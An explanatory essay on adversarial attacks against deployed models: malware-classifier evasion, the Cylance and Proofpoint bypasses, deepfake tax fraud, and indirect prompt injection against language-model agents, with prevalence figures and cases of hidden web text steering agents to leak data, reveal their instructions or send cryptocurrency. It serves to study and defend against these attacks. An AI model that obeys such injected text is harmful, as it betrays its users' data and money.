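A malware classifier often works on a list of features extracted from a program, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. An attacker with access to the model can calculate which features to change. The attacker then needs a real program that has the changed features and still works.

For a picture this step is easy, because the attacker can set each pixel directly. For software there is generally no formula that leads from the desired features back to a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that an attack on real files has to meet:

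- **Available changes.** An attacker may be able to add code safely but not remove any.
- **Preserved function.** The altered malware must still do its harmful work.
- **Plausibility.** The file must look ordinary to a person who inspects it.
- **Surviving preprocessing.** Other software may strip out unused code before the classifier receives the file, and the attack has to survive this.

The last constraint is the closest digital equivalent to printing and photographing a picture, because an automatic step can destroy the attack before it reaches the model.

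When an attacker adds real code to a malicious app, the code also brings in features the attacker doesn't want. Suppose a linear classifier gives the app a score of +2.2 and flags anything above zero. The attacker finds harmless-looking features that each lower the score by 0.8, so three would be enough if they could be added alone (2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2). But each comes with supporting code whose other features raise the score by 0.3. Each addition therefore lowers the score by only 0.5, and the attacker needs five (2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3).

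Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working adversarial file can exist only if a suitable change in the file's features exists. The reverse doesn't hold, so an attack that succeeds on a list of features may never become a usable program. Many malware papers test attacks only on features, and their success rates can mislead in the same way as results on digital images that nobody has printed.

### Android malware that still runs

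The group then built an attack that meets all four constraints. The attack adds pieces of code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones so that the added code never runs. To keep the modified apps inconspicuous, the group let each added piece request at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

The group attacked DREBIN, a well-known research classifier that it had trained on apps from 2017 and 2018. Every malicious app that the group's software finished altering evaded the classifier. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

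The attack was just as successful against a hardened version of the classifier, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The hardened version stopped none of the completed attacks, and it also detected fewer malicious apps when there was no attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, it detected 4,108 (69.0%), which is 1,222 fewer than the 5,330 (89.5%) detected by the ordinary classifier.

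These results are good evidence that having to keep the file working doesn't protect a classifier by itself, but they are weaker evidence about commercial products. The attackers knew everything about the model, and the researchers left out apps that crashed their code-editing tool. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but couldn't check every function. They also mixed old and new apps at random, so the classifier had already trained on apps from the same period as the ones it was tested on. DREBIN examines code without running it, and a system that monitors what a program does might still catch the malware.

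The argument that attackers have simpler means also applies to malware filters. Raff and colleagues write that criminals can evade modern antivirus software with cheap packing tools, which scramble a program's contents until it runs. Pierazzi and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that antivirus companies often treat packing itself as a sign of malware, so an attacker who wants to send out thousands of files may prefer code that looks normal. The two claims are hard to reconcile fully. How well packing works probably depends on how many false alarms an antivirus company will accept, because honest developers pack their programs too.

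### A video game and an antivirus product

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. They added text from a popular video game to the end of a malicious file without changing the malicious code. According to SC Media, this worked because Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

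Skylight's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives a success rate of 100% on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% on a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own testing at 50%. Even at the lower rate, an unskilled criminal could have got half of an existing stock of malware through without rewriting any of it.

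The researchers analysed the model closely, found its bias and exploited it with a simple trick, much as McAfee's researchers ended up using a strip of black tape. They didn't need to optimise a perturbation. Skylight's chief executive called the attack a "world-first" in press coverage that is also in the AI Incident Database. Raff and colleagues consider it a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, described in 2005, in which a spammer adds words that are common in legitimate email. Both descriptions may be fair, since the idea was old but its successful use against a security company's main product was new.

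Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and sent customers an automatic update on 21 July. The update removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, wrote that "we do not expect an easy solution", because attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. It reached this view partly because researchers had easily fooled similar networks with images, but said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes tampering harder.

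The following month a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference supported CERT's view. CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* reports that the winner evaded the contest's malware classifiers every time by adding plain text to files.

Raff and colleagues regard a robust model as one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case, because attackers could buy the product and test files on it privately. They also class the attack as one that researchers disclosed to the company, with no confirmed criminal use.

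### A copied spam filter

The case of Proofpoint, an email-security company, is closer to the attacks in the research literature. Its spam filter wrote scores into the headers of emails it processed. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them and use the copy to learn how to write emails that score well. This is a black-box attack through a substitute model, as in Papernot's experiments with hosted classifiers. Scores are more useful to the attacker than labels because they reflect every improvement, while a label changes only when an email crosses the threshold.

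So the attack did involve calculation, but it produced a better choice of words, not an invisible perturbation. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the live system did not detect the researchers' emails.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusts its scoring for each recipient. Other parts of the product handled viruses. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and told customers how to keep the scores from reaching outsiders.

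The company had an obvious interest in a low rating, but its main point is sound, because the researchers had beaten only one component and a spammer has to beat the whole system. Frequent updates protect less than they appear to, since an update spoils the copy only if it changes the scores of the words the spammer relies on.

A second filter reduces the damage without removing the attacker's advantage. Suppose one filter normally lets through 5% of malicious emails, an attack raises this to 85%, and an independent second filter lets through 10% of whatever reaches it. Out of 1,000 malicious emails, 5 get through both filters without the attack and 85 with it. The second filter cuts the total tenfold in both cases, but the attack still gets 17 times as many emails through. If both filters react to the same words, the second one helps less.

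### Stolen faces

Fraud against face-based identity checks has caused much larger documented losses than either of these cases. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. They took $77 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the case in 2021.

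Like the masks and wigs that people used against ID.me, the deepfakes were a simpler trick, with no known perturbation. The software recognised the face it was shown, but someone else was submitting the invoice. It did not make the kind of strange mistake a model makes when it labels a turtle a rifle, so a robust model would have been little help. Raff and colleagues recommend registration in person and a cryptographic key, which the real taxpayer could use to sign each invoice.

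### Instructions in place of perturbations

Language models are the strongest current counterexample to the view that attacks on a model's inputs have little practical impact. In prompt injection, as in the attacks on medical models, someone puts instructions in material the model reads to make it follow them instead of its user's or developer's instructions. Researchers call the attack indirect when the instructions are in a web page, email or document that the model processes in normal use.

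The weakness comes from how these models take in text. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection* that a model receives "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", the small units into which software breaks text. The developer's instructions and the text of an outside web page arrive in the same sequence, and nothing in it reliably separates commands from material to be summarised. Training can make a model tend to treat the two differently, but can't guarantee that it will. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem engineers can solve once and then stop working on.

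Whether prompt injection produces an adversarial example depends on the definition. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which includes prompt injection. A definition that requires a small calculated change to an otherwise normal input excludes most of it. The mistake is also different, because a classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign has misidentified its input, while a model that follows an injected instruction has usually interpreted the words correctly but followed an instruction from the wrong person.

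### How common is it, and how often does it work?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the best count so far of instructions injected into web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then discarded matches that were tutorials or news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently.

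The table gives the apparent purposes. Some instructions had more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI programs | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
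| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions reflect a conflict between website owners and the programs that collect their content. Owners had placed 78.4% of the instructions on their own sites, and only 13 in the whole collection were attempts to steal data. The instructions were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the cases.

The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which gives clues about where each piece of text came from.

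By these figures, the risk is very small for someone whose AI assistant reads pages at random. With injected instructions on eight pages per million and a 1.1% chance that the assistant follows one, it would do so about once in 11 million pages, and the result would usually be nonsense. But an attacker can also target assistants directly. Someone who sends a malicious document to 10,000 assistants could expect 20 to follow its instructions, even if the chance for each is only 0.2%.

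The trials also used the crude templates that people had put on websites, and tested them only on summaries. Researchers who write instructions for a particular target do far better, as the tests on medical chatbots showed. An assistant that can send email or make payments can also do more damage by following a single such instruction.

### From pranks to theft

Google's own scan of the web had similar results. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as finding mostly experiments and pranks by individual website authors. Some pages carried commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is fast growth for three months, but a percentage is a poor measure of the threat when the starting number is small.

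The security company Forcepoint ran a parallel study. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites suggested organised tools.

Later reports describe clearer criminal intent. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Both reports are evidence of attempts, but neither establishes how much money anyone has lost.

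Researchers keep finding weaknesses in products that people use. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through documents the model consulted. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a commercial coding agent, which an attacker could exploit once a user had opened a malicious project and sent the agent a message. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) recounts how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Like Skylight's attack, these cases show that the attacks work on real products.

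The best-confirmed use of prompt injection outside a laboratory was by a large company, Alibaba Cloud. In December 2026, the company said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. The admission confirms that Alibaba Cloud used prompt injection on real visitors, but it doesn't show whether any agent handed over its user's data.

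Defenders have begun to use the same weakness against AI agents that break into networks. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes deceptive prompts that lead an attacking agent to decoys and dead ends. In tests, these prompts cut the agents' success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. A 91% cut means the attacker needs about 11 times as many attempts per success. If both figures come from the same test, each attempt cost about twice as much, presumably because the agents wasted time on the decoys. The result suggests well-placed instructions can affect an agent far more strongly than the crude templates on websites do.

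### What the catalogues count

Public catalogues make attacks on AI look both more and less common than they are. For ordinary software, security teams rely on a shared list of numbered flaws called CVEs. The Proofpoint weakness has a CVE number, but the CERT Coordination Center's note on Cylance includes none, although the Cylance attack was at least as serious. In NIST's entry, the Proofpoint weakness is listed under "Incorrect Comparison", a category from conventional programming that hardly describes a model someone can copy.

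Other catalogues list demonstrations together with incidents that caused harm. AVID (2023) labels the Cylance bypass an adversarial example, and the AI Incident Database lists it beside failures that injured people or cost them money. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mainly from a well-known list of supposedly real attacks kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Only the Chinese tax fraud clearly involved criminals who profited by deceiving a model.

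In the RAND report *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear criteria for recording such weaknesses. They identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and find that many can be only partly patched, so a catalogue that marks each flaw as open or fixed would describe them poorly. They treat the text a model receives as a major point of exposure, but rate weaknesses in training data as a greater overall risk than anything an attacker can type into a finished system.

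### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that prompt injection is a plain-language trick that has little to do with the perturbations the Illinois group discussed in 2017. Attackers write a sentence and hide it, without computing a gradient or training a substitute model, and anyone who saw the sentence would understand it. On this view, prompt injection is another of the simpler methods that attackers prefer, and it supports the case that calculated attacks matter little in practice.

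This is right about the technique. None of the malicious uses described here is known to have involved an optimised perturbation, and the success of hidden instructions is no evidence that a printed pattern will fool a moving car's vision system.

The comparison with simpler means fits hidden instructions less well. A bag over a stop sign hides it from human drivers too, and a burglar who swaps the labels in a database doesn't need the model to make a mistake. Hidden instructions are also simple, but they work only because of how the model handles its input. A person reading the same page would ignore them or never notice them.

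A company that agrees with the sceptics and decides that calculated perturbations are too rare to justify a robust model saves money and avoids losing accuracy, but it still has to limit what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text. Training a model to resist small changes in its input doesn't obviously protect it against a clear sentence that tells it to do something else.
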